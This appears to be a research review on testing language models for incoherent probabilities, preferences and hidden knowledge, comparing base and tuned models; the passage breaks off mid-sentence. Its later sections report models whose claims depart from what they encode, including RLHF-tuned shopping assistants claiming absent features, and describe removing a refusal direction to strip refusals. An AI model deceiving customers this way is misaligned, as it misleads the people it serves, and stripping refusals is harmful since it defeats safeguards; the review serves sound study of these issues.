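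As Qwen3 models got larger, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend there was noisy. In a separate experiment with small networks trained to imitate an optimisation procedure, bias fell faster than variance as network size increased.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. They add that their tasks had no serious mismatch between the training objective and what the designers wanted. They worry that where such a mismatch exists, bias would come to dominate as models improve. A reward that favours what raters like over what is true would be such a mismatch, and it could lead a model to make the same errors on every attempt.

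Averaging groups of up to 32 answers reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. Averaging would reduce noise in the recalibration test in the same way, but it would not remove contradictions that the model repeats every time.

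## Test the model's probabilities and preferences for contradictions

Researchers who test current chat models for coherence usually find contradictions, but many have tested only finished assistants, so their results can't show whether preference training is responsible.

### One set of questions from elicitation to verdict

Potash compared a model's direct estimates with estimates assembled from its other answers. In one test item, three invented news sources report on whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%. The prompt also gives the share of careful sources, the base rate for claims of this kind and each source's track record, but the model has to infer whether a source called the Gazette is careful.

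Let $X$ be the closure and $C$ the statement that the Gazette is careful. The law of total probability requires

$$P(X) = P(C)\,P(X \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(X \mid \text{not } C)$$

The researcher asks for the five probabilities in five separate conversations. The model's answers in the table are invented. The correct values satisfy $0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$. Suppose the model is overconfident on other questions with known answers, and the best recalibration map multiplies its log-odds by 0.8.

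| Question | Correct value | Model's answer | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the plant close? | 0.307 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Is the Gazette careful? | 0.258 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Is the Gazette careless? | 0.742 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Will the plant close, if the Gazette is careful? | 0.114 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Will the plant close, if the Gazette is careless? | 0.374 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Closure, assembled from the last four answers | 0.307 | 0.275 | 0.30 |

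Before recalibration, the direct answer of 0.40 and the assembled answer of 0.275 differ by 0.56 in log-odds. Recalibration reduces the gap only to 0.52, so overconfidence explains little of it.

The researcher then repeats all five questions word for word. Suppose the recalibrated gap is 0.52, 0.31, 0.60 and 0.45 on four passes. The average is 0.47 and the variance between passes is 0.015, so noise contributes about $0.015/4 = 0.004$ to the squared average. Subtracting the noise leaves a contradiction of $\sqrt{0.47^2 - 0.004}$, which is still 0.47 to two decimal places.

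The model's judgements conflict on this item. To assess the model as a whole, you need to repeat the calculation over many items, and to assess preference training, you need to run those items on the checkpoints from before and after it. If the earlier checkpoint also has a residual of 0.47, preference training didn't make this contradiction larger.

None of these steps uses the correct value for the plant. The assembled estimate is closer to the truth in this invented case, but across the seven models Potash tested, it was closer in only 39% to 49% of cases, depending on the model.

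### Probability judgements in current models

Potash found that the models passed the simplest checks. When a hidden fact had two or three possible values, a model's probabilities for them typically summed to within 0.02 of 1. Failures appeared when the model had to infer the hidden fact and reason through it. The table gives, in log-odds, the average gap between direct and assembled estimates and the part that remains after subtracting variation between three wordings.

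| Model | Average gap | Lasting part (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

The lasting part can exceed the average gap because it is based on squares, which give more weight to a few large violations. DeepSeek V4-Pro was nearly exact on most items and consistently wrong on a few. For the two most coherent models, the average gap is less than two percentage points.

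The size of the gap depended heavily on the kind of item. When a fault-diagnosis problem described its probabilities only in words such as "usually", the average gap was 0.11 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.08 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On verbally described claims that were true only if several linked parts were all true, the gaps rose to 0.80 and 0.64.

Potash reports that the lasting gaps mostly varied from item to item and had no common direction, and concludes that a fixed correction can't remove them. That holds for a correction that shifts every answer by the same amount, but sharpening can also produce gaps in both directions. Suppose a hidden fact is equally likely to be true or false, and the event has a probability of 0.2 in one case and 0.4 in the other, so 0.3 overall. Doubling all the log-odds puts the direct answer 0.20 below the assembled one in log-odds. With probabilities of 0.8 and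 0.6, it ends up 0.20 above. Halving the log-odds would remove both gaps. Potash didn't fit a correction that rescales log-odds, so some of the lasting incoherence may still be calibration error.

Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence in a model's forecasts of stock returns. They gave the model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and divided the next day's possible return into four ranges. Alone or combined, these ranges make 14 events, such as "a small fall" or "anything except a large rise". They asked the model for each event's probability in a separate session, and repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date.

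By betting against these forecasts, an opponent could guarantee an average profit per unit staked that ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. In other words, making the 14 forecasts coherent would mean changing at least one by an average of 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding can account for a profit of at most 0.00005. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate.

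The researchers ran most of their further experiments on GPT-OSS-120B because it had looked unusually coherent in early tests. Adding an irrelevant remark from the person asking increased incoherence up to tenfold. The largest increases came when the person expressed optimism about the stock, or said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%". Even mentioning that the person's phone battery was at 70% had a statistically significant effect.

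One possible reason is that every answer shifts toward the same number. Suppose a model would give an event a probability of 0.4 and its opposite 0.6. If the remark moves each answer a third of the way to 0.7, the answers become 0.50 and 0.63, which add up to 1.13 instead of 1.

Noise explains little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, since 95% of its answers were the same on all five passes. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt reduced the incoherence almost to the level of rounding error. The model could therefore produce a coherent set of forecasts when it saw the events together, but it didn't use such a set when asked about each event separately.

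Filbry and colleagues found a similar contrast with questions about future political, economic and social events. They tested three rules: the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1, an event can't be less likely than a narrower one it includes, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B ten scenarios for each rule. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, the models broke the rules more than half the time in almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked them in a single conversation, Gemini broke the rules in 10% of the scenarios and Gemma in one of 30.

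These rates count how often a model broke a rule, so a difference of one percentage point may count as much as a difference of thirty. The rates also don't separate noise from lasting conflict. The stock forecasts and Potash's items are therefore better evidence of how serious the incoherence is.

Filbry and colleagues also tested whether models updated their beliefs consistently in a game of twenty questions about animals. They used each model's own judgements of how well each answer fitted each animal to calculate the probabilities those judgements implied. They then compared these with the probabilities the model gave after seeing all the answers. Without reasoning, the two sets of probabilities soon diverged for all five models. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

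None of the three studies tested a base model, so we can't tell from their results whether the contradictions came from pretraining, supervised fine-tuning or preference training. Comparing models from different developers doesn't identify the source either, because those models also differ in training text, size and architecture.

### Preferences and values

A model's preferences can contradict one another even if it never states a probability. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, its choices form a cycle, and no ranking fits them. When there are no cycles, we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the model always picks the outcome with the higher number.

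Mazeika and colleagues argued in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that language models have coherent preferences of this kind. They asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, over many pairs. According to the summary in *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), a utility function fitted the choices, the choices were stable when repeated and largely free of cycles, and coherence increased with the model's scale and capability. Incoherence might therefore be a weakness of small models that fades with scale. But a trend across model sizes can't show what preference training does, because that requires comparing two versions of the same model.

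Ajayi and colleagues doubted that fitting utilities to a fixed set of choices shows much, because the fit may not extend to new cases. They took 100 of the same outcomes and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming what they call a ladder. Their instructions included the example of a generator ranging from poor to excellent quality. They then compared all seven versions with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each.

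If a model chooses the ordinary generator over some other outcome, it should also choose the excellent generator over that outcome. The generator's win rate should therefore never fall as its quality rises. If the seven win rates are 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.48, 0.75 and 0.90, the whole series fails because of the small dip from 0.50 to 0.48. The table gives the share of series without any dip for the six models that the researchers tested both with and without reasoning.

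| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning raised the share for five models and lowered it for GLM-4.5. Model size had no consistent effect, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both settings. When researchers asked the models to directly compare two versions on the same ladder, the models chose the better one 97% of the time on average, so the dips don't seem to come from disagreement about which version was better.

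An important weakness of this measure is that it counts a flat series as having no dips. If a model prefers a cure for a disease to every generator, good or bad, its win rate is zero throughout and the series passes. That preference is coherent, but the result doesn't show whether the model ranks generators consistently. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, also had unusually flat series. Only 58% of them showed a statistically detectable trend with reasoning on, and 64% with reasoning off, the two lowest figures in the study.

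Reasoning may have had a similar effect on the GPT-5.4 models. In all three, the share of series with a detectable trend was 9 to 12 percentage points lower with reasoning on. Some of the apparent gain in coherence could therefore come from the models' choices depending less on the quality of the outcome.

Other evidence on reasoning is mixed. Potash found no sign that a model's answers to the same item became more coherent when it happened to reason for longer. Switching reasoning on or off changes how a trained model computes its answer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any training stage.

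### Base models compared with tuned models

The direct evidence on post-training comes from older models. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, compared Llama 2, Llama 3 and Yi with their base models. They used GPT-4 to generate 8,000 questions, including paraphrases and translations, on more than 300 topics such as euthanasia and women's rights. They measured how much a model's answers changed between paraphrases of one question and between different questions on one topic.

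Their measure uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of answer probabilities, $P$ and $Q$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

For each group of questions, they found a central set of probabilities and averaged the distance between it and the model's probabilities. This average is zero if the model gives the same probabilities every time. With two options, it reaches about 0.46 if the model is certain of one answer for half of the questions and certain of the other for the rest.

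The base models were generally more consistent, especially within topics. The difference was considerable for Llama 3, but both versions were more consistent than 84 human participants, who were each questioned on one topic.

| Inconsistency within topics | Average | Lowest topic | Highest topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3, tuned | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| People | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.44 |

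The base Llama 3 model was moderately inconsistent on both women's rights and euthanasia. Tuning made it entirely consistent on women's rights but almost maximally inconsistent on euthanasia. Across paraphrases, Llama 3 was an exception to the general pattern because the tuned model was more consistent than the base model.

This design can link inconsistency to post-training, but not to preference training in particular, and Moore and colleagues note that they had no access to the fine-tuning data that might explain the difference. The measure may also exaggerate the effect of tuning, because it depends on how confident the answers are. Suppose a base model gives "support" a probability of 0.6 on half of the questions about a topic and 0.4 on the other half. Its inconsistency is 0.07 if we calculate the divergence with natural logarithms and take the square root, a method that gives the stated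 maximum of 0.46. If tuning then raises every probability to the power 2.5 and rescales, as in the sharpening case, the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27, and the inconsistency rises to 0.17.

The model favours the same answers as before, and adjusting a single temperature would restore the original score. Since post-training tends to sharpen answer probabilities, some of the difference between the base and tuned models could be calibration error. Moore and colleagues didn't recalibrate the models, so we don't know how much. But sharpening can't explain the whole pattern, because it doesn't account for Llama 3's improvement on paraphrases.

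Different answers within a topic aren't always contradictory. A person can consider euthanasia morally wrong and still think it should be legal. If tuning gave a model more detailed positions, its answers within a topic could vary more without conflicting. A change in the model's answer between true paraphrases of a question is better evidence of incoherence, and the result for Llama 3 was reversed on paraphrases.

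Ajayi and colleagues included one base model, GLM-4.5 Base, and their result suggests the opposite. Only 10.1% of its series had no dips, compared with 79.5% for the tuned model with reasoning off. Taken at face value, these figures mean that post-training made GLM-4.5's preferences far more coherent.

But the researchers scored the base model from its token probabilities, whereas they calculated each of the tuned models' win rates from 20 choices. Win rates based on so few choices often tie, and a tie doesn't make a series fail. If the base model's win rates came directly from its probabilities, a fall from 0.612 to 0.611 would. The base model's dips do seem to have been small, because its series were about as close to a shape without reversals as those of the best tuned models, and 87% showed a detectable trend. A fair comparison would score both kinds of model the same way and ignore differences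 too small to matter.

The two comparisons therefore show effects in opposite directions, and the scoring method could have produced much of the difference in each. Neither separates the effect of preference training from that of the rest of post-training.

### Ways these tests mislead

Many preference tests allow only two answers, so a model with no preference still has to choose. If a model is indifferent between three outcomes and chooses arbitrarily in each pairwise comparison, two of the eight possible combinations of choices are cycles. A quarter of such triples would therefore look like contradictions, even though the model has no conflicting preferences. Repeating the question may not expose the problem, since a model at temperature zero will tend to make the same arbitrary choice each time. Offering a "no preference" option helps, as does treating choices with probabilities close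 to one half as ties.

In Moore and colleagues' experiments, most models became slightly but not significantly more consistent when they could answer "I don't know". The researchers also asked models for arguments about each question instead of a choice, and had Llama 3 judge which side the arguments favoured. Models were generally somewhat less consistent in this format than in multiple choice, so a good score on a multiple-choice test may not carry over to ordinary conversation.

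The order of the options can create contradictions or conceal them. A model that always picks the first option will appear to reverse its preference whenever the researcher swaps the two. But if the researcher orders every pair by the same master list, the same model will appear to have perfectly coherent preferences, because it will always choose the option nearer the top of the list.

Averaging over both orders doesn't fully solve this. On the ladders, a model that always picked the first option would win exactly half of its comparisons at every level of quality, and the resulting flat series would pass. Along with the average, researchers should report how often the model chooses the same option after the order is swapped. In Moore and colleagues' study, most models with fewer than 34 billion parameters showed an order bias, while the larger ones didn't.

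Refusals cause a different problem, because an assistant may decline questions that a base model would answer. Suppose a tuned model answers "yes" to eight of ten paraphrases of a question and declines the other two. If the researcher records the refusals as "no", a fifth of the model's answers appear to contradict the rest. If the researcher drops them, the model looks perfectly consistent, even though the wording affected whether it answered.

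Rescaling token probabilities can hide a refusal. If a model gives "A" a probability of 0.03, "B" 0.02, and the opening words of a refusal 0.95, rescaling the two options produces 0.60 and 0.40. This looks like a mild preference for "A", but the model would almost never have chosen either option. It is therefore safer to count refusals as a separate outcome and to report the permitted answers' total probability before rescaling.

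Andrews and Sarkar repeated a request whenever the model refused, returned an error or gave a malformed answer. For GPT-OSS-120B, they retried about 1.2% of requests, nearly all because of rate limits or provider and response errors, so retrying probably had little effect on the averages. On questions about contested values, where refusals may be common and may depend on wording, retrying could remove much of the inconsistency that a researcher wants to measure.

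Mistakes in extracting a model's answers can also look like incoherence. Some models give their answer first and then explain it with other numbers, so a program that takes the last number in the reply will record the wrong one. When Potash improved the program that extracted probabilities, the recorded answer changed for 125 of Claude Haiku 5.5's 1,890 prompts.

A model can be consistent because it ignores the question, which is perhaps the most serious trap in comparing base and tuned models. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models multiple-choice questions from six standard tests, with each question in its original wording and five paraphrases. On average, the models changed their answer at least once on 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the test.

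Accuracy and consistency were positively correlated (0.79) among models with more than 15 billion parameters, but negatively correlated (−0.51) among smaller ones. Some of the weakest models gave the same answer, often a wrong one, whatever the wording.

The base model Mistral Nemo was right on 24% of the questions, about what guessing among four options would achieve, while its tuned version was right on 63%. Five other weak models, three of them instruction-tuned, had almost the same accuracy as the base model on each of the six tests. We would expect this if they all gave the same option number every time, but it would be an odd coincidence if they were guessing independently. Lunardi and colleagues told the models to reply with only the number of the correct answer, and a base model has no training in following such instructions.

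A model that always chose option 1 before tuning would score perfectly for consistency across paraphrases. If tuning ended that habit and the score fell, a researcher could wrongly conclude that tuning had damaged the model's coherence. Comparing different questions on the same topic partly guards against this mistake. In Moore and colleagues' English questions on controversial American topics, "yes" meant support for the topic only 65% of the time, so a model that always answered "yes" would appear inconsistent. But a model that always gave both answers a probability of one half would still appear consistent.

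A researcher can guard against this by giving both models the same few solved examples in the prompt, so that the base model has a pattern to continue. Before the researcher compares their consistency, both models should answer factual questions in that format with accuracy well above chance. Questions about values have no answer key, so the researcher can instead change a question so that its answer should reverse. For example, a model that answers "yes" when asked whether it supports a policy should answer "no" when asked whether it supports repealing it. If it gives the same answer to both, its answers aren't evidence that it holds a position on either.

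## Compare what the model says with what its activations encode

The tests so far compare a model's outputs with each other, so they can't detect a model that gives the same false answer under every wording while its activations represent that answer as false. Comparing the model's answers with a probe's readings of its activations might detect this.

### From statements to a table of disagreements

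The comparison has five steps:

1. Collect short statements on several topics whose truth is not in doubt.
2. Record the model's activations for each statement and train a probe on some of the topics.
3. Test the probe on the remaining topics.
4. Ask the model about a fresh set of statements, and recalibrate both its answers and the probe's readings on questions with known answers.
5. Sort the fresh statements by what the answer and the probe each indicate, and how confidently.

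A probe learns whatever best separates the true statements from the false ones. If most of the false statements contain "not", the probe may detect negation instead of falsehood. Including the negation of every statement prevents this.

Testing on new topics shows whether the probe has learned something more general than its training material. Du and colleagues trained theirs on five sets of statements, such as ones about inventors and chemical symbols, and tested it on a sixth. The probe also needs testing across prompt formats. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained a probe for Llama 3.3 70B on plain text and applied it to statements in chat format. At layer 56 it ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time, but at layers 24 to 30 it did no better than chance. A researcher who had picked one of those middle layers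 might have concluded that chat formatting erased the model's knowledge.

To measure a probe's noise, the researcher can train several probes on different samples of the statements and count how often they disagree. Repeating a question doesn't reveal this noise, because a probe returns the same score whenever it reads the same text. Conflicts between a probe and the model's answers mean little unless they are more common than conflicts between probes.

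For the last step, *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) divides each reading into three levels by the probability it gives the correct answer: below one third, between one third and two thirds, and above two thirds. Combining the levels of the two readings gives a grid of nine cells.

| | Model's answer confidently wrong | Model's answer uncertain | Model's answer confidently right |
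|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe confidently right** | "Deception" | Heterogeneity | Agreement |
| **Probe uncertain** | Model confabulation | Agreement | Heterogeneity |
| **Probe confidently wrong** | Agreement | Probe confabulation | Probe error |

Confabulation means that the model gives a confident wrong answer to a question on which the probe's output is uncertain. Heterogeneity means that the probe and the model's answers do well on different questions. Only the top left cell contains cases where the two confidently disagree, which is what people mean when they say that a model knows the truth and says something else. Liu and colleagues put "deception" in quotation marks because they don't claim that the models intend to mislead anyone.

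In one example, a model is asked whether Sting is a police officer. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and "no" 0.20, so the correct answer, "no", gets 0.22 when the two are rescaled to sum to 1. The probe gives "yes" a 0.1 chance of being correct. This counts as confident opposition. But Sting is a singer whose band was called the Police, and an association between the two names would explain the answer without any hidden intent.

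Recalibration can move statements between cells. If a model is right on only 65% of the answers it gives 0.90 confidence, those answers belong in the middle column, and the wrong ones no longer count as confidently wrong. Some opposition remains even when both readings are perfectly calibrated. Of 1,000 answers with 0.90 confidence, about 100 will be wrong, and a good probe will be confidently right about some of those. The researcher should therefore compare the number of confident oppositions before and after preference training rather than expect zero.

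### Disagreement in models that never had RLHF

Liu and colleagues applied the table to GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two base models from 2019 and 2021 that had no post-training of any kind. They used yes/no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions with two options (SciQ), and true or false claims written by crowd workers (CREAK). These are the accuracies for GPT-J:

| | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
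|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average of the two | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

The probe was more accurate than GPT-J's answers on all three sets. This does not by itself show that the activations encoded more than the answers expressed, because a difference in accuracy is only the net result of disagreements in both directions. If the errors on SciQ were independent, the probe would be right and the answer wrong on 14.1% of questions, and the reverse would happen on 9.6%, which gives the observed difference of 4.5 points. On BoolQ and SciQ, Liu and colleagues found that the answer did better than the probe nearly as often as the reverse, and that the two rarely disagreed confidently.

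Averaging the model's answers with the probe's raised accuracy on SciQ from 88.6% to 90.5%. This suggests that the model's answers reflect information that the probe misses, because if they were just a distorted version of what the probe detects, including them shouldn't help.

Much of the remaining disagreement came from uncertainty. The probes were well calibrated on all three sets, while GPT-J's answers were reasonably calibrated on SciQ and poorly calibrated on the other two. In a typical mismatch, therefore, GPT-J gave a confident wrong answer, while the probe gave the right answer only a slightly higher probability than the wrong one.

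Confident disagreement between the probe and the model's answers was common only on CREAK, where the answers were no more accurate than chance. Liu and colleagues used one prompt for each set of questions and think a better one would probably change the CREAK results substantially. GPT-J may not have processed the prompt as a question about truth. The probe also made many confident errors on CREAK, so it wasn't a reliable measure of the information in the model.

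These models had never been through preference training, so a gap between a probe and an answer isn't evidence that preference training caused it. The models were also small and weak by current standards, and confident disagreement between probe and answer might be more common in a modern assistant.

### Why a probe isn't a record of belief

A probe can extract information that the model doesn't use. The activations for a sentence about Paris may also encode its length and language, most of which has no effect on whether the model calls the sentence true. A linear probe can also miss information that the model does use, because the model may encode it in a form the probe can't detect. To test whether the model uses a particular direction, researchers change the activations along it and observe the output. Changing activations can also alter a model's reports about itself, which matters when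 comparing those reports with its behaviour.

A probe also learns from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, whereas Liu and colleagues had the model answer from a single prompt with no such examples. When they fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs, its answers became more accurate than the original model's probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK. On BoolQ, the probe was still 1.7 points more accurate. Some of the apparent hidden knowledge was therefore due to the probe's additional training. Including solved examples in the prompt reduces this advantage, as does fitting a recalibration map to the answers.

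Truth also correlates with other properties, such as how likely a sentence is to appear in ordinary text. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026) tested eight existing probes on models playing characters who reject established facts, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, and all eight had weaknesses on test sets that separated truth from properties correlated with it. The paper also introduces a probe that passed these tests, so the problem may be how researchers have trained probes rather than probing itself.

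Some methods don't require truth labels. Du and colleagues mention earlier work that uses logical consistency to find a truth direction, by searching for one that gives a statement and its negation opposite values. Such a probe can't serve as evidence that the activations are coherent, because it was trained to give coherent results. Researchers have also trained language models to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. This lets them look for content they hadn't thought to label, but the generated descriptions may include plausible claims that don't reflect the activations, so researchers need to check the method on activations whose content they already know.

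### The truth direction before and after tuning

Du and colleagues compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with two tuned versions. Meta's Instruct model went through all of the company's post-training, while the other, from the Tülu project, had only supervised fine-tuning. The truth directions of the three models were very similar, as measured by the cosine of the angle between each pair, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

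They then trained a probe on the base model and applied it unchanged to the Instruct model's activations. For comparison, they trained a second probe on the Instruct model.

| Statements about | Base model, own probe | Instruct model, own probe | Instruct model, base model's probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.1% | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish translations | 97.2% | 95.2% | 98.9% |
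| Inventors | 92.7% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Animal classes | 97.2% | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| Assorted facts | 77.1% | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The two probes never differed by more than 3.8 points on the Instruct model, and the base model's probe was slightly better on average. If post-training had disrupted how the network represents true and false statements, the base model's probe should have done much worse, because it wasn't trained on the tuned model.

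The direction also affected the model's answers. The researchers added it to the activations for false statements, or subtracted it for true ones, and measured how far the model moved toward the opposite verdict. A score of 1 means complete certainty in that verdict. In the Instruct model, the base model's direction scored between 0.66 and 0.90, compared with 0.62 to 0.88 for the Instruct model's own. This partly answers the objection that probes find information the model doesn't use.

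Post-training apparently kept the base model's ways of representing facts but also added new ones. Du and colleagues copied the activations for a true statement into a run on a false one to see whether the model's output would change from "false" to "true". Copying from the base model to a tuned one almost always worked, but copying from a tuned model to the base model often failed.

The representation of refusal changed much more. Du and colleagues found a refusal direction in each model by comparing its activations for harmful and harmless requests. The Instruct model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction lowered this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction lowered it only to 95%. Adding the base model's direction to the Instruct model's activations on harmless requests made it refuse only 8% of them, while adding its own direction made it refuse all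 of them.

The Tülu model's refusal direction also differed greatly from the base model's, even though the Tülu model had received only supervised fine-tuning. These results therefore don't show that preference training in particular changes the rules about what to say while leaving the encoding of facts alone. The Tülu and Instruct models are also separate descendants of the same base model, so the difference between them isn't the effect of a preference-training stage. Measuring that effect requires a model family with a published checkpoint after every stage, such as OLMo.

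The statements were also simple and uncontroversial, and each prompt contained two true and two false examples with their labels. No prompt involved a user who might prefer a false answer. The results show that the truth direction persists after post-training, but the damage that critics attribute to RLHF might appear only when a false answer would earn a better rating.

Du and colleagues also investigated why tuned models differ in confidence from base models. They examined entropy neurons, which are neurons in the final layer that make the output distribution sharper or flatter without changing the order of the tokens, much as temperature does. These neurons were largely the same in base and tuned models and had similar properties, so they don't explain the change in confidence, even though adjusting the temperature can largely correct it in some models.

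### A confidence signal that the output doesn't reflect

A model's stated confidence can also be compared with what its activations encode about its chance of success. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked the base model Qwen2.5-7B to solve problems without mentioning confidence. They then trained a probe to predict, from the activations at the end of the prompt, how often the model would get each problem right over 50 attempts. The probe's predictions correlated with the actual success rates at 0.80.

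Stated confidence came from a separate prompt, which asked the model to rate its chances without solving the problem. A probe could also predict this number from the activations, but it used a different direction from the one that predicted success. The cosine between the two directions was below 0.04 at every layer, so they were nearly orthogonal.

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, so a low cosine between two fitted probes is weak evidence on its own. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity and found them about as far apart as random sets. But the result depends on the method. When they calculated each direction as a difference between group averages, the cosine rose to 0.26 at one layer. When the model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in the same reply, the cosine fell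 as low as −0.63, so the two directions were largely opposed.

They then tested whether the direction for stated confidence survived tuning by taking it from each base model and adding it to, or subtracting it from, the tuned version's activations. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B normally stated an average confidence of 88%. Subtracting the direction lowered this to 11%, and adding it raised it to 96%. The stated confidence of tuned Qwen and Mistral models also fell and rose steadily, which general damage to the activations wouldn't explain.

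Miao and Ungar suggest that tuned models are overconfident because they fail to read out a signal they still have. Their transfer experiment supports only part of this explanation. It shows that the direction controlling stated confidence persists after tuning, but a different direction predicts success, and they reported its detailed results for the base model. Even if both directions survive tuning, they were already disconnected in the base model. Preference training may have raised stated confidence, but it can't have caused that disconnection.

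The probe may also be detecting how hard the problem looks instead of anything specific to the model. Long problems with unfamiliar notation are harder for most solvers. A simple control is to train a classifier on the problem's text alone. If it predicts the model's success as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy isn't evidence of self-knowledge.

Miao and Ungar used the probe to choose how strongly to adjust the stated confidence for each problem. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this reduced Mistral's expected calibration error from 0.351 to 0.033. This is useful in practice, but it required problems with known answers to train and calibrate the probe. A correction fitted to the stated confidence alone, without the activations, would also have reduced the error. The result would show that the activations add information only if the corrected confidence separated solved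 from unsolved problems better than the original did.

### Political knowledge behind balanced answers

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) applied the idea of preserved structure to politics. She had earlier trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that was good at telling the tweets of Republican members of Congress from those of Democrats. In the new study, she gave the base and tuned models 84 sentence openings, such as "Medicare for All would", and measured where the activations fell along the probe's direction.

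The scores had a range of 1.75 for the base model and only 0.40 for the tuned model. When continuing a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, the base model wrote in the organisation's own voice, while the tuned model described it as a conservative think tank and listed its positions.

Tam also broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. She identified five features linked to recognisable partisan arguments, such as attacks on President Biden. Some were active in the base model on some of the 84 prompts, but none was active in the tuned model on any of those prompts. When she artificially added two of these features, the base model's text became partisan while the tuned model's stayed balanced. She concludes that tuning left the partisan structure in place but cut its connection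 to the output.

The evidence for this conclusion has gaps. The probe came only from the tuned model, and Tam cautions that the base model's scores can't be read as partisan positions. The probe's success shows that the tuned model represents which party a text resembles, as we would expect of any model that can discuss politics. Adding a feature moved the partisan score by the same amount in both models, but this follows from the arithmetic of adding a fixed vector and isn't a finding about either model.

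"Cut" is also too strong. In earlier work, Tam made the tuned model produce partisan text by pushing its activations along the full partisan direction. Those activations can therefore still affect the output, though adding the two individual features wasn't enough to produce partisan text.

This case is relevant to preference training because Meta trained Llama 3.1 with DPO, along with supervised fine-tuning and rejection sampling, in which a developer generates several answers and trains on the best. Tam's comparison covers all three methods. In any case, balanced answers are consistent with knowledge of partisan arguments, because encyclopedia writers need the same knowledge to describe both parties fairly.

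### When claims depart from the model's own probabilities

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence against RLHF because they compared models before and after RLHF training. They take the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard to truth.

In their experiment, the model acts as a shopping assistant and is given the features of three products, while the customer sees only the prices. The customer asks about one feature. The researchers varied whether the assistant's information about the cheapest product listed that feature as present, listed it as absent or left it unspecified. They recorded how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature.

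| What the assistant knows | Llama 3 8B before RLHF | After RLHF | Llama 2 7B before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

To check whether the models had become confused about the products, the researchers asked about the feature in a separate multiple-choice question and used the probability of the first token as a measure of the model's belief. This measure is an answer probability, not a probe of the model's activations, so the experiment compares two outputs. It still addresses the same worry, because one is a direct answer and the other is a claim made to a customer.

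They summarise the relation between the two with the Bullshit Index:

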